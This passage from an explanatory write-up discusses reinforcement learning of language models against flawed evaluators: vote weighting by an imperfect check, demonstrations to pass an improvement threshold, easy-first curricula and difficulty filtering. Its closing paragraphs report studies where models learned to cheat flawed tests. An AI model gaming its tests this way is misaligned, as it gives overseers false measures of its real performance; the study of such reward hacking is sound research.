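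Low precision doesn't matter much here. Suppose 8 of 64 answers are correct, 12 share one wrong answer and the other 44 are scattered. The check approves 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so about 30% of the answers it approves are correct. If an approved answer counts as five votes instead of one, the correct answer gets 27.2 votes on average and the popular wrong one gets 21.6. The correct answer wins because the check approves it at three times the rate. The advantage would disappear if the check tended to approve that particular wrong answer.

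According to Gupta and Joshi, discarding every unapproved answer made results worse, probably because it left too few votes. The gains from weighting were mostly small. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. It gained 0.2 points on the two easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and about 2 on the other three. This fits the finding by Liao and colleagues that majority answers are wrong more often on harder problems. The method has to write and run a program for each of the 64 answers.

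### Getting the policy past the threshold

A developer can also leave the evaluator unchanged and improve the policy another way. The simplest way is to fine-tune the policy on correct demonstrations before reinforcement learning. In the earlier example A, J turns positive once the policy is right 20% of the time, and a policy that starts at 15% slowly gets worse. If the policy reproduces its training data exactly after each round of fine-tuning, a single round with 7% demonstrations raises it to just above 20%, and it then improves without more demonstrations.

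A smaller share is enough if the demonstrations stay in the mix. With 2% in every round, the same policy passes the threshold in the fifth round, and even a policy that starts at zero eventually passes it. This works without improving the evaluator because near the threshold its harmful effect is so weak that a few reliable examples outweigh it. Real fine-tuning is less exact, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not recommendations. Demonstrations also require a person or a stronger model that can solve the problems, and there may be none for the hardest ones.

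Training can start with easier problems, which requires no demonstrations. The policy is right more often on these problems, and LLM judges reject fewer correct answers to them, so J is more likely to be positive. This can help with harder problems only if what the policy learns carries over to them, and it delays training on the problems that matter most. Exploration bonuses are a weaker remedy, since they can keep a correct answer available without making it the most probable one.

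Choosing the easier problems also requires a reliable measure of difficulty. PRIME uses an exact checker to measure the policy's accuracy on each prompt, and keeps only prompts where that accuracy falls within a set range with a lower bound of 20%. A flawed evaluator would let through many problems that are too hard. If its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 30%, a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time appears to be solved 33% of the time.

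No published experiment seems to have given copies of one model different amounts of demonstration data and then trained them all against the same flawed evaluator. In the closest work, by Khalifa and colleagues, two of the six models fine-tuned on demonstrations later cheated. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models without this fine-tuning also learned to cheat, though their real performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

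The demonstrations therefore gave no visible protection, but a few of them contained cheating, so this tested contaminated demonstrations rather than good ones. When Khalifa and colleagues selected demonstrations by true performance instead of by their score on the flawed tests, the models no longer learned to cheat.
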